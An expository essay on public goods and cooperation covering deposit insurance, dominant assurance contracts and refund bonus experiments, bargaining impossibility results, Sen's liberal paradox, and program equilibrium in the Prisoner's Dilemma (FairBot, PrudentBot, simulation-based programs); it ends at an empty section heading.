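There is evidence that deposit insurance creates moral hazard. The economists Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache studied 61 countries between 1980 and 1997 and found that explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely, especially where institutions were weak. In the United States, Congress raised the insurance limit to $100,000 in 1980, partly to help struggling savings and loan associations, which specialised in mortgages. The FDIC had worried about the size of the increase and suggested $60,000. Insured deposits kept many insolvent associations going while they made riskier investments. More than a thousand associations failed between 1986 and 1995, costing taxpayers about $124 billion, though high interest rates and lax supervision also contributed.

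On the other hand, uninsured depositors did little to restrain Silicon Valley Bank. It nearly quadrupled in size between 2018 and 2021, funded almost entirely by their money, and they withdrew it only when it was too late for the bank to correct its mistakes. The FDIC accepts that the threat of a run can discourage banks from taking risks, but calls runs a costly form of discipline because they force hasty sales and can spread to other banks. A later study by Deniz Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt and Min Zhu found that where deposit insurance was generous, banks were riskier in the years before the 2008 financial crisis but safer during it, and that good supervision reduced the harm.

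The evidence therefore supports insurance combined with strict supervision, but it doesn't settle how much insurance is best. Dybvig thinks complete insurance is better than limited insurance. The FDIC warns that unlimited cover could encourage excessive risks and would require a fund 70 to 80% larger. It favours higher limits for business payment accounts. It also suggests restricting withdrawals of large uninsured deposits, which would make runs less likely by taking away some of the freedom that insurance preserves.

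## Pledge contracts and the limits of voluntary agreement

Deposit insurance leaves depositors free, but taxpayers can't opt out of backing it. A contract that binds only the people who sign it would avoid this compulsion, but people may refuse to sign even when all of them would gain.

Suppose ten farmers live on a flood plain. A dike would be worth 30 to each of them and would cost 200, so building it would gain them 100 in total. Half a dike would be useless, and the finished dike would protect everybody behind it, including those who paid nothing. Economists call something that protects or benefits even those who don't pay for it a *public good*.

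### Paying only if the others pay

*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) uses the example of a dike to separate two reasons a farmer might not contribute. He may expect the others to pay and hope to benefit for free, or he may expect them not to pay and not want to waste his money. The second reason can stop even people who would never exploit their neighbours, if they don't know that their neighbours feel the same way.

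An *assurance contract* removes the risk of waste because each farmer promises 20 but owes it only if all ten sign. It also makes free riding impossible, since the dike won't be built if anyone refuses. If all ten sign, each gains 10 and would lose that gain by refusing, so everyone signing is a Nash equilibrium.

But nobody signing is also an equilibrium, because a farmer who expects two others to refuse gets nothing whether he signs or not. Of the 1,024 possible combinations of signing and refusing, 1,014 are equilibria, and the dike goes ahead in only one of them. If signing takes a little trouble, such as a walk to the town hall, the only equilibria left are everyone signing and nobody signing, because a farmer who expects refusals then has a reason not to sign.

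### Paying people when the pledge fails

Tabarrok's *dominant assurance contract* also pays the signers if the pledge fails. For example, an organiser might promise 5 to each signer if fewer than ten sign.

| Other farmers who sign | Refusing brings | Signing brings, without the 5 | Signing brings, with the 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Eight or fewer | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Signing is now better whatever the others do, so all ten sign and the organiser never has to pay the 5. Tabarrok compares this to the guarantee in Diamond and Dybvig's model of bank runs. The contract removes the bad equilibrium for this dike, but another project would need its own contract.

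The farmers could not easily fund this payment themselves. If nine sign and one refuses, the signers are owed 45, and the farmer who refused has not agreed to pay anything. The organiser takes that risk in the hope of a profit. By charging just under 30 she could keep nearly all of the 100 the dike creates, though Tabarrok expects competition between organisers to push the price down to 20. He also assumes that someone can make her pay if the pledge fails, so the contract depends on a body that enforces promises. The farmers still keep their own aims and remain free to refuse.

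The contract's failure also has to be final. After one refusal, the dike is still worth 270 to the other nine, so they have good reason to write a new contract. A farmer who foresees this may refuse the first contract to get the dike for free. In Tabarrok's story the approaching flood sets a deadline, but many groups don't have one.

### One reluctant farmer

Suppose one of the ten farmers values the dike at only 15. The dike is still worth 285 to the group, more than its cost of 200, but he won't pay 20 for it. The other nine sign, the pledge fails, and the organiser owes them 45. Everyone would gain if he paid 10 and the others paid about 21 each. But if the organiser offered a discount to anyone who claimed to value the dike less, all ten farmers would have a reason to make that claim.

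She could instead require only nine signatures, at 22.50 each. If all ten farmers value the dike at 30, each gains 7.50 by signing but 30 by being the one who doesn't. Tabarrok shows that if nobody randomises, exactly nine sign in every equilibrium and the dike is built. But the contract gives the farmers no way to decide who the free rider will be. If they choose independently and follow the same random rule, each signs with a probability of about 84%, and the pledge succeeds 52% of the time. Without the payment of 5, those figures are 75% and 24%. The payment more than doubles the success rate, but the organiser loses about 13 per attempt on average, so she would have to charge more or promise less.

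If the organizer of a pledge could permanently exclude people who didn't sign, as with a gated bridge, signing would be the best choice however many signatures she required. But Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, find that some people may profit by staying out while others pay, then negotiating for access later. Once the bridge is built, its owners gain by letting a latecomer cross for almost any price.

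An organiser usually doesn't know how much each person values the good. In one of Tabarrok's examples, each person's value is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. The most profitable contract for a large group then requires about half of them to sign, and it succeeds only half the time, even if the good costs nothing to make. Tabarrok's formula implies that the expected profit grows only with the square root of the group's size, although he describes it as proportional to the size. A good worth 50 in total to 100 people would bring the organiser about 2, and one worth 5,000 to 10,000 people would bring about 20. The organiser does much better when people's values are similar. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a LessWrong post, argues that these contracts can't raise much money under most realistic conditions, because it is hard to identify many people who all value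 the good above some minimum.

### Refund bonuses in the laboratory

In experiments, researchers call the payment for a failed pledge a *refund bonus*. Cason and Zubrickas (2017), in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, ran the first experiment on these bonuses and found that people responded broadly as the theory predicted, with some systematic deviations.

Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, then tested bonuses in a setting closer to online fundraising. Students in groups of ten each had a private value between 20 and 100 for a project that needed 300 in pledges. They had two minutes to pledge as much and as often as they liked. They could see the running total but couldn't withdraw a pledge. Two projects with different bonus rules always ran side by side. Every project was worth at least 469 to its group, so any failure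 wasted a possible gain.

| Bonus if the project failed | Projects that succeeded | Average shortfall of failed projects | Average bonus paid per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 86 | 0 |
| 20% of all pledges | 60.5% | 29 | 21 |
| 20% of pledges made in the first minute | 67.0% | 50 | 13 |

The early bonus and the bonus on all pledges both did better than the plain contract, but the difference between the two bonuses could easily be due to chance. Without a bonus, groups that started slowly rarely recovered, apparently because people gave only when others did. When every pledge earned a bonus, many people waited until the last few seconds, and their groups sometimes missed the target. The early bonus reduced this delay and could pay for itself. If a project cost 273 and the organiser kept any surplus, she would earn about 16 on average with the early bonus, 15 with no bonus and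 3 with the bonus on all pledges.

A third of the projects still failed under the best of these rules. In Tabarrok's original contract a farmer can only sign or refuse, but these students could also pledge a small amount and leave the rest to others. Cason and colleagues prove that a plain assurance contract has equilibria in which the project cannot succeed, and that a suitable bonus eliminates them. Even with that bonus, people can still fail to agree on who pays how much.

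A newer experiment by the same three economists resembles the example of the dike that needs only nine signatures. A buyer can assemble the property only if several owners agree to sell, but an owner who holds out can earn more. According to Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), bonuses raised the number of sales by 35% in the second half of the sessions, and sales reached the required number nearly twice as often.

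These results are encouraging, though the contract's inventor helped to produce some of them, and real donors may face bad projects. Bonuses might also help donors identify good projects. *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2024) argues that organisers with strong projects are more willing to offer bonuses because they are less likely to have to pay them. Refunds alone may achieve less. *No Refund, No Problem* (Jacobson and Spraggon, 2025) found that automatic refunds raised contributions only weakly in a related game where contributions bring some return even if the total falls short of the target.

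### Why large groups have trouble agreeing

The economist Paul Samuelson argued in 1954 that no decentralised system of prices could provide public goods at the best level, because each person gains by pretending to want them less than they do. In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok calls refund bonuses a challenge to this conclusion. But his 1998 paper focuses on getting people to contribute and treats finding out what they want as a separate problem. Samuelson's argument was about that second problem, and the case of the reluctant farmer shows that it remains.

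Hidden values can block agreement even between two people. Suppose Rose wants to buy Bill's cap. Each values it at between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely, and each knows only their own value. Rose has a reason to understate her value and Bill to overstate his. An intermediary could remove these incentives by charging Rose the value Bill states and paying Bill the value Rose states, since neither could then get a better price by lying. But if Bill values the cap at 30 and Rose at 80, the intermediary takes in 30 and pays out 80, losing 50.

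Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that any scheme that completes every worthwhile trade and leaves both people free to refuse must use outside money. Without outside money, the best scheme completes only those trades where Rose values the cap at least 25 more than Bill does. The theorem assumes that neither can be sure a trade is worthwhile. If both knew that Bill's value was below 50 and Rose's above it, they could always trade at 50.

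In larger groups, agreement can fail even without this uncertainty. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) studies decisions that need everyone's consent when people's private values are independent of one another. Under mild conditions, the chance that the group makes an efficient change falls towards zero as the group grows. In one example, this happens even though everyone knows the change would be efficient.

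The dike illustrates the reason. Suppose each of the ten farmers has a 90% chance of valuing the dike at 30 and a 10% chance of valuing it at 15, and that it costs 20 per farmer however many there are. If all ten must sign at the same price, they succeed in building it 35% of the time. If each farmer can instead pledge either 15 or 20.60, and the dike goes ahead when at least nine pledge the higher amount, the success rate rises to 74%. A farmer who values the dike at 30 has a reason to pledge the higher amount, because a low pledge might stop it from being built.

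Let H be the chance that the dike goes ahead if a farmer claims to value it at 30, and L the chance if she claims 15. Farmers who value it at 15 won't pay more than that, so a farmer who values it at 30 can gain at least 15L by claiming 15. She will claim 30 only if the scheme charges her at most 30H − 15L on average. The payments from both kinds of farmer together cover the cost only if 9H is at least 14L, which means H − L must be at least 5/14 of H. But in a large group, one pledge hardly ever decides the outcome.

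But H − L is the chance that her claim decides the matter, which is at most about 13% with 100 farmers and 1.3% with 10,000. Under any scheme, H therefore can't exceed about 37% with 100 farmers or 4% with 10,000, even though the dike is almost certain to be worth much more than it costs.

If nobody could refuse, a government could charge everyone 20. In a group of 10,000, about 9,000 people would gain 10 each and 1,000 would lose 5 each. The right to refuse protects those 1,000 from a small loss, but it prevents a much larger gain for the others. The government could compensate the losers only if it knew who they were.

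What people can refuse depends on what they own to begin with. In *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, Neeman (1999) shows that some arrangements of property rights allow an efficient voluntary agreement, while under others efficiency requires slightly coercing people into taking part. In Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), Tabarrok suggests that private contracts could supply bridges, harbours and canals, but that fleets and armies may need different institutions. That seems sensible, since national defence serves millions of people who value it very differently.

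### Refusing to negotiate

Agreement can fail even when everyone knows everyone else's values. According to the *Coase theorem*, people who can make and enforce agreements without cost will reach an efficient outcome. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, object that if an agreement is truly voluntary, people must first decide whether to take part in the bargaining.

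Suppose again that all ten farmers value the dike at 30, and that those who attend a meeting will build it and share the cost if it is worth more to them together than it costs. Seven are enough, because the dike is worth 210 to them and costs 200. Each of the seven pays 28.57 and gains 1.43, while the three who stay at home gain 30 each. This is an equilibrium because if any of the seven left, the other six would not build, and the one who left would lose the 1.43.

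Now suppose that attending costs each farmer 2 in lost time. Even if exactly six others attend, so that the dike depends on him, a farmer would lose 0.57 by attending. If seven or more others attend, he gets the dike anyway. Staying at home is therefore best whatever the others do, so nobody comes, and a cost of 2 each prevents a gain of 100. Dixit and Olson conclude that the efficient equilibrium doesn't survive even very small transaction costs, and they outline a kind of coercion that would restore efficiency.

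A rule that all ten must attend would solve the problem if the farmers stuck to it. But if only seven came, they would want to ignore the rule and build the dike anyway, just as the nine signers would want to write a new contract.

In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen find that agreements between two players are efficient in their model, but that with more players and voluntary participation, every consistent equilibrium is inefficient in some situations. In *Coalitional Power and Public Goods*, Ray and Vohra (2001) find that even with full information and binding agreements, everyone cooperates only in some cases, because people may form separate coalitions. These results all assume that people are free to stay out of an agreement, a freedom that a tax takes away.

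### When nobody can see who worked

The economist Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that people can also fail to cooperate after everyone has joined. Unlike the members of Radner's teams, his team members have separate interests, and nobody can see how hard each one works.

Suppose Rose and Bill are business partners who share their output equally. Each can work at a personal cost of 3, which adds 4 to the output. If both work, they produce 8 and each gets 4, for a net gain of 1. But Rose receives only 2 of the 4 she adds, which is less than her cost of 3, so she doesn't work, and neither does Bill.

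No other way of sharing the output helps, because nobody can tell which partner shirked when output is 4. For both to prefer working, each partner's pay would have to fall by at least 3 when output fell from 8 to 4. Their combined pay would then fall by at least 6, but output falls by only 4, so at least 2 of the remaining output would have to go to someone outside the partnership.

Suppose Rose and Bill agree to get 4 each when output is 8 but only 0.9 each when it is 4, with an outsider keeping the other 2.2. If Bill works, Rose gets 1 by working and 0.9 by shirking, so she works. But if Bill shirks, she loses 2.1 by working and nothing by shirking, so both shirking is still an equilibrium. The outsider could remove it by fining each 2.2 when output is zero. Working would then be best for each, whatever the other did.

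This arrangement lets the partners choose their own effort without supervision, but it gives the outsider a reason to want one of them to shirk. She gains 2.2 if exactly one partner shirks, so she could pay Rose 0.2 to shirk and still come out 2 ahead. The partners would then face the problem Hurwicz raised of who guards the guardians.

### Rules with no bad equilibrium

A *mechanism* is a set of rules for what each person may do and what happens as a result of their choices. A plain assurance contract is a mechanism with one good equilibrium and many bad ones. Eric Maskin asked when a mechanism could have only good equilibria, whatever the people in it want, which economists call *full implementation*. Tabarrok's contract achieves it when all ten farmers value the dike at more than the price and all ten must sign.

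In work first circulated in 1977, Maskin showed that not every goal can be fully implemented. The goal must satisfy *monotonicity*, which means that an outcome that is right in one situation must stay right if people's preferences change without any alternative rising above it in anyone's ranking. With three or more people, this condition is also nearly sufficient.

King Solomon's judgment fails the test. Anna and Beth both claim a baby, and Solomon threatens to cut it in half. Each woman's first choice is to get the baby herself. The real mother's second choice is for the other woman to have it, while the impostor's is for it to be killed. Giving the baby to Anna is therefore Beth's last choice if Anna is the mother but her second choice if Beth is, and it is Anna's first choice either way. Suppose the women's actions form an equilibrium that gives Anna the baby when she is the mother. The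 same actions are still an equilibrium when Beth is the mother, because neither woman has gained a reason to change hers. So no mechanism that uses only these three outcomes can rule out the wrong result.

Maskin assumes that the people in a mechanism know one another's preferences, though the designer may not. They keep their own aims and choose freely within the rules, but they can't leave. If a farmer could ignore the mechanism and still be protected by the dike, he would have the same reason to stay at home as he had when Dixit and Olson's meeting was voluntary.

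## Individual rights against unanimous preference

The economist Amartya Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that even a tiny area of private choice can conflict with the principle that society should not choose one outcome when everyone prefers another. A farmer's freedom to stay away from a meeting about a dike can harm everyone else who lives behind it, but Sen's conflict can arise even over choices that seem to concern only one person, such as what to read at home.

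Sen's example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two possible readers, usually called Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would most enjoy making Prude read it, but would rather read it himself than let it go unread.

| | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| **First** | Nobody reads | Prude reads |
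| **Second** | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| **Third** | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

Suppose each man has the right to decide whether he himself reads the book. "Prude reads" and "nobody reads" differ only in what Prude does, so his preference should decide between them, and it rules out "Prude reads". Lewd's preference should likewise decide between "Lewd reads" and "nobody reads", and it rules out "nobody reads". That leaves "Lewd reads", but both men would rather Prude read the book than Lewd, so unanimity rules this out too and completes a cycle in which every outcome loses to another.

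Sen's cycle needs only two people and no vote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Nicolas de Condorcet described a similar cycle in majority voting in 1785. If a third of the voters rank three options x, y, z, a third rank them y, z, x, and a third rank them z, x, y, then two thirds prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x.

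### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is about rules that turn people's rankings of outcomes into a choice for society. It shows that no rule can always choose something and also meet three conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- *The weak Pareto principle*: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, society does not choose y when x is available.
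- *Minimal liberalism*: at least two people are each *decisive* over at least one pair of outcomes. This means that if such a person prefers either outcome in the pair, society does not choose the other while the preferred one is available.

The third condition requires two people because one person's rights would cause no conflict. Society could follow that person's ranking in everything and never go against a unanimous preference.

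The conflict can arise even when the two people's rights have no outcome in common, unlike in the book example. Suppose Rose ranks four outcomes D, A, B, C from best to worst, and Bill ranks them B, C, D, A. Rose is decisive over A and B, so her preference for A rules out B. Bill is decisive over C and D, so his preference for C rules out D. Both prefer D to A and B to C, so unanimity rules out A and C, and no outcome is left.

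### Two copies of the book

Pattanaik and Xu (2006) point out in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics* that with only one copy of the book, somebody has to allocate it, so the example is not really about two people making their own decisions. If each man has a copy, both can read it, which adds a fourth outcome. Suppose Prude likes this outcome least and Lewd likes it most. The table lists Prude's payoff first.

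| | Lewd doesn't read | Lewd reads |
|---|---|---|
| **Prude reads** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Prude doesn't read** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

These are the payoffs of Rose and Bill's giving game, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Prude "gives" by reading and Lewd "gives" by not reading. Each again does better by keeping, whatever the other does, so Lewd reads and Prude doesn't, though both would prefer the reverse.

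In this example, each man cares three times as much about what the other reads as about what he reads himself. Prude loses 1 from reading the book and 3 from Lewd's reading it. Lewd gains 1 from reading it and 3 from Prude's reading it. If Prude lost only 0.5 from Lewd's reading, he would rather let Lewd read the book than read it himself. The two men would then no longer agree that "Prude reads" was better, and free choice would be Pareto-efficient. With payoffs like these, free choice is Pareto-inferior only if both men care more about the other's reading than about their own.

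More tolerance from either man could therefore remove the conflict, because Lewd would read and nobody would regret it. More sympathy could also remove it. If each gave the other's payoff a weight above 1/3, Prude would read to please Lewd and Lewd would abstain to spare Prude. Sen (1996), in *Rights*, suggests that thinking about the paradox may itself matter to how people form their preferences when their lives are interdependent. But a theory of rights can't rely on this, since people most need their rights when their neighbours are intolerant.

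### Rights as limits on social choice

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that Sen had misunderstood what a right is. He held that people exercise their rights, which fixes some features of the world, and society then chooses among the remaining possibilities, so a right does not determine how society should rank two outcomes. Once Lewd has read his copy and Prude has put his away, society has nothing left to decide about the book. Suzumura, an economist who helped develop this approach, traces a series of later game-theoretic accounts of rights to Nozick's remarks.

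Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) define a right by the actions open to a person, and use an example about shirts to show why outcomes should not define it. Bill and Rose can each wear a white or blue shirt. Bill wants their shirts to match, and Rose wants them to differ.

| | Bill's ranking | Rose's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| **First** | Both white | Bill white, Rose blue |
| **Second** | Both blue | Bill blue, Rose white |
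| **Third** | Bill white, Rose blue | Both white |
| **Fourth** | Bill blue, Rose white | Both blue |

Neither Bill nor Rose knows the other's tastes, so each cautiously picks the shirt whose worst possible result is less bad, which for both is white. Since Bill is wearing white, Rose would have preferred to wear blue. If she is decisive over that pair of outcomes, society has violated her right, even though she chose her own shirt and nobody interfered.

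If Bill and Rose instead both hoped for the best, Bill would still wear white but Rose would wear blue, so the outcome would change even though their preferences had not. Pattanaik and Xu conclude that a rule that derives outcomes from preferences alone is a poor way to describe people choosing for themselves.

Sen's definition has a further problem if Bill and Rose each have full control over their own shirts. Whatever they are wearing, one of them would prefer to change his or her own shirt, given what the other is wearing. Their rights therefore rule out all four outcomes, even without the unanimity requirement. The philosopher Allan Gibbard found this kind of conflict between rights in 1974.

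These are good reasons to define the right to choose a shirt or a book by what a person may do. That definition removes the contradiction, because Prude and Lewd can both exercise their rights, and Lewd then reads the book. But each still gets 1 when both could have had 3. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) accepts that his formulation captured only one aspect of liberty, whether people get what they would choose in their private lives, and left out the other, whether they are in charge of the choice. But he denies that attending only to the second resolves the paradox. Pattanaik's *The Liberal Paradox* (1996) finds close counterparts of Sen's theorem when rights consist of permitted actions.

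A list of permitted actions may also be too simple. Pattanaik and Xu give the example of an employer who may dismiss a worker, but not because of the worker's religion. Whether the dismissal violates a right depends on the employer's motive, which the list leaves out.

The conflict also returns when people decide which rights to have. Suppose Prude and Lewd can vote for a law that makes Prude read the book and forbids Lewd from reading it. If they care only about who reads what, each gets 3 under the law and 1 under free choice, so both would vote for the law, and anyone who wants to protect their rights would have to overrule a unanimous vote. If each also valued making his own decision at more than 2, both would vote to keep their rights, and free choice would no longer leave them worse off than the law.

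Some other accounts of freedom face the same difficulty. The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a "republican" account, in which people are free when nobody has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily. List (2004) argues in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* that this account is formally very similar to Sen's minimal liberalism and vulnerable to a version of Sen's paradox. On the blog Mapping Ignorance, Zamora Bonilla reports a 2019 proof by Chung that individual rights can still conflict with the Pareto principle under more refined assumptions than Sen's.

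### Should the right or the preference give way?

Another response keeps Sen's definition but grants fewer rights. Saari and Petron (2006), in *Negative externalities and Sen's liberalism theorem*, consider letting people be decisive only when their choices don't impose strong negative effects on others. They interpret Sen's cycles as signs that people are creating difficulties for one another through their choices. This fits the original example, where Prude's refusal to read takes Lewd from his first choice to his last, and Lewd's decision to read does the same to Prude.

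But the only harm either man suffers is his dislike of what the other does. If that is enough to remove a right, people could lose the right to practise a religion because their neighbours hated it. Limiting a right is much easier to defend in cases of smoke or noise, which do harm whether or not the neighbours disapprove.

Sen thinks personal liberty and unanimous preference both matter, and that either can give way to the other, depending on the case. He thinks the balance should reflect the priorities people themselves endorse. Comparing how strongly they feel would not settle the conflict, because a person's claim to decide a private matter rests on its being private. On this view, it is irrelevant that Prude cares three times as much about Lewd's reading as about his own. Prude might even agree that his distaste shouldn't count against Lewd's right to read.

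In *Rights*, Sugden (1993) discusses Sen's complaint that theories based on permitted actions are too inflexible to trade one violation of rights against another. Sugden argues that if rights matter for contractarian reasons, roughly because they are terms on which people could agree to live together, there are good reasons to refuse such trade-offs. Sen's approach works better in emergencies, but it gives people less certainty about which choices are theirs.

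### Giving up the right by agreement

If Prude and Lewd can bargain, they may not need anyone to weigh their claims. Gibbard proposed that people could waive their rights. In the version with one copy, Prude has a right not to read the book, but if he uses it, Lewd will read the book, which Prude likes even less than reading it himself. Gibbard's rule therefore treats Prude's right as waived. Lewd keeps his right because using it never leads to anything he likes less than the book going unread. So Prude reads the book, which both men prefer to Lewd reading it. Gibbard proved that rights with this exception are always compatible with the Pareto principle.

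His rule infers the waiver from Prude's ranking, whether or not Prude has agreed to anything. With two copies, Prude would be foolish to give up his right alone, because Lewd would then read as well and Prude would get 0. He needs Lewd's promise in return, but each can get 4 instead of 3 by breaking his own promise. They could make the promises binding with a contract, as the farmers did to pay for their dike.

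Sen gave two answers to this proposal. The first is that people may decline the bargain. Prude can think it would be better if he read the book and Lewd didn't, and still not want to control what Lewd reads. Lewd may feel the same about making Prude read something he hates. A defender of contracts can reply that if both men refuse, they evidently care about more than who reads what, which the original rankings left out. That seems right, but it supports Sen's point that people can agree that an outcome is better without wanting a contract to bring it about.

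His second answer concerns enforcement. Someone would have to make sure that Lewd was not reading in secret and that Prude was reading, not just turning the pages. Sen thought that supervising people's private lives like this would threaten liberty far more than the original loss did.

The amount of supervision needed depends on the penalty because, as in the giving game, a cheat must expect to lose more than 1. With a fine of 100, inspectors would need to catch only slightly more than one violation in a hundred, but a single mistaken accusation would be ruinous. If the two men traded promises about a new book every month, and were patient enough, they could do without the fine, as Rose and Bill did. Each would still need to check whether the other had kept his word, unless they trusted each other.

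Whether the contract reduces their freedom depends partly on what their rights include. If your right to decide what you read includes the power to trade that decision away, a court respects the right by enforcing the contract and takes away one of your options by refusing. Nozick held a strong version of this view and thought a free system would even let people sell themselves into slavery. But if the right is to decide at the moment of reading, an inspector who makes Prude continue violates it, even though Prude freely agreed to the contract last week.

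Before Prude signs the contract, he may read or not read. Afterwards he is not allowed to stop reading. The action-based definition does not by itself settle whether he now has fewer rights or has exercised a larger set he already had. That depends on whether the original list of permitted actions included signing such a contract.

Societies sometimes prevent these bargains on purpose. Suppose Rose cares mostly about a national election and Bill mostly about a local one. Both might gain by agreeing to trade votes, but if the ballot is secret, neither can check that the other kept the agreement. Secrecy also prevents an employer from checking whether his workers voted as he told them to.

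## Computer programs that read each other before choosing

Prude and Lewd needed an inspector because neither could tell whether the other was keeping his promise. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considered players who each write a computer program to make the choice, where each program can read the other's code before it acts. He showed that selfish players can then cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma that they play only once, even though nobody punishes them afterwards. He builds on John von Neumann's idea from the 1940s that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

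### Giving only to an identical program

Rose and Bill play the giving game once, and each submits this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, give. Otherwise, keep." The two texts match, so both programs give and each player gets 3. If Rose submits a program with any other text, Bill's program keeps, and she gets at most 1. Bill is in the same position, so neither player gains by changing programs if the other doesn't. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a *program equilibrium*, meaning a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs.

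In the original game, Rose could keep while Bill gave. Now she can't change her choice without changing her program, and Bill's program responds to the change. Tennenholtz points out that the computer only works out what each player will do and doesn't need the authority to carry it out. But something must make the result binding, or Rose could submit her program and then keep her cap.

The program is older than Tennenholtz's paper. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) finds it in work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) explains that the program doesn't need special access to its own code, because programmers can write a program that reproduces its own text.

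Its weakness is that it depends on the exact text. If Bill writes the same rule with an extra space or in another programming language, both programs keep. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that someone from a different community could easily write a slightly different version. Rose could list other programs that hers should accept, but she would have to think of them all in advance.

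### Giving on the strength of a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program that responds to what the other program does, however that program is written. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will give to it. If it finds one, it gives; otherwise, it keeps. As long as its methods prove only true statements, FairBot never gives to a program that keeps.

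Two FairBots both give when they meet, though the reason is less obvious. Each gives only if it can prove that the other gives, which depends on what the other can prove about the first. This rule alone would be consistent with both giving or both keeping. They give because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem is that if a formal system includes ordinary arithmetic and can prove "if statement A has a proof, then A is true", it can also prove A itself.

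Let A be the statement that both FairBots give. If A has a proof, each FairBot can find a proof that the other gives, so A is true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove A. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other gives, and both give.

The argument behind Löb's theorem is short. It starts with a system that has already proved that if A has a proof, then A is true. Logicians can construct a sentence L that means "if L has a proof, then A is true". Suppose L does have a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has one. Combined with L itself, this gives a proof of A, so A is true. The system has now proved that if L has a proof, then A is true, which is exactly what L means. L therefore has a proof, and A follows.

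Real programs can't search forever, but Barasz and colleagues note that a limited search is enough if the limit is high. FairBots also give to each other when they are written in different programming languages, or even when they use somewhat different proof systems.

A more trusting program might give unless it can prove that the other keeps. When two of these programs play each other, both keep, because Löb's theorem now yields a proof that both keep. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) analyzed this program paired with a FairBot that has the same search limit. Swapping "give" and "keep" throughout one program turns it into the other, and in their proof system this symmetry means the two must make opposite choices. FairBot never gives to a program that keeps, so FairBot keeps and the trusting program gives.

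FairBot also gives to a program that always gives, and gets 3 when it could have had 4 by keeping. Barasz and colleagues therefore prefer PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would keep against one that always keeps. PrudentBot gives to itself and to FairBot, but not to unconditional givers. They defend not giving to unconditional givers with the example of a cold virus that could have mutated to make you much sicker but didn't. You wouldn't repay it by infecting your friends. No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent, because someone could write an opponent that gives to every program except that one.

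### Simulating the other program

Cooper and colleagues point out that if the other program is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything about what it will do. A simpler approach is to run the other program and see what it does. But if both programs try this, each run starts another run, and neither program ever finishes.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids the problem with a program that gives immediately with a small probability p. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would treat it and does the same. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations ends as soon as one gives immediately, and all the earlier ones copy it, so both players get 3. If p is 0.1, the chain averages ten programs.

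Now let Bill submit this program and Rose submit one that always keeps. Bill's program gives with probability p and otherwise copies her program and keeps. Rose gets 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p on average, which is less than 3 if p is below 2/3. She can't gain by giving only some of the time either. If her program gives with probability q, Bill's gives with probability p + (1 − p)q, and Rose gets

1 − q + 3(p + (1 − p)q) = 1 + 3p + (2 − 3p)q.

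If p is below 2/3, this rises with q, so she does best by always giving. Oesterheld compares his program to Tit for Tat, and the calculation supports the comparison, because the chance of another simulation, 1 − p, must be above 1/3, the same threshold as for patience in the repeated game.

This assumes that Rose's program can't distinguish a simulation from the real game. If it could, it would give during the simulation and keep during the real game.

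The table shows what a player using the program on the left gets on average against the program at the top, when p is 0.1.

| | Always gives | Always keeps | FairBot | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always gives** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **Always keeps** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.3 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Simulator** | 3 | 0.9 | 3 | 3 |

FairBot and the simulator also cooperate because of Löb's theorem. If there were a proof that the simulator always gives, FairBot would give, and the simulator would then always give, either straight away or by copying FairBot.

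A third player makes simulation much harder. If each program simulates both of the others, each simulation starts 2(1 − p) more on average, or 1.8 when p is 0.1, so the number of simulations can grow without limit. Simulating one opponent at random doesn't always help, because if Bill's program keeps, Rose's can't determine whether Bill's is cheating or punishing a third player who cheated first. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which set how many rounds of simulation they run. They also prove that without shared random numbers, simulation can't sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

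### Bad and unfair outcomes are still stable

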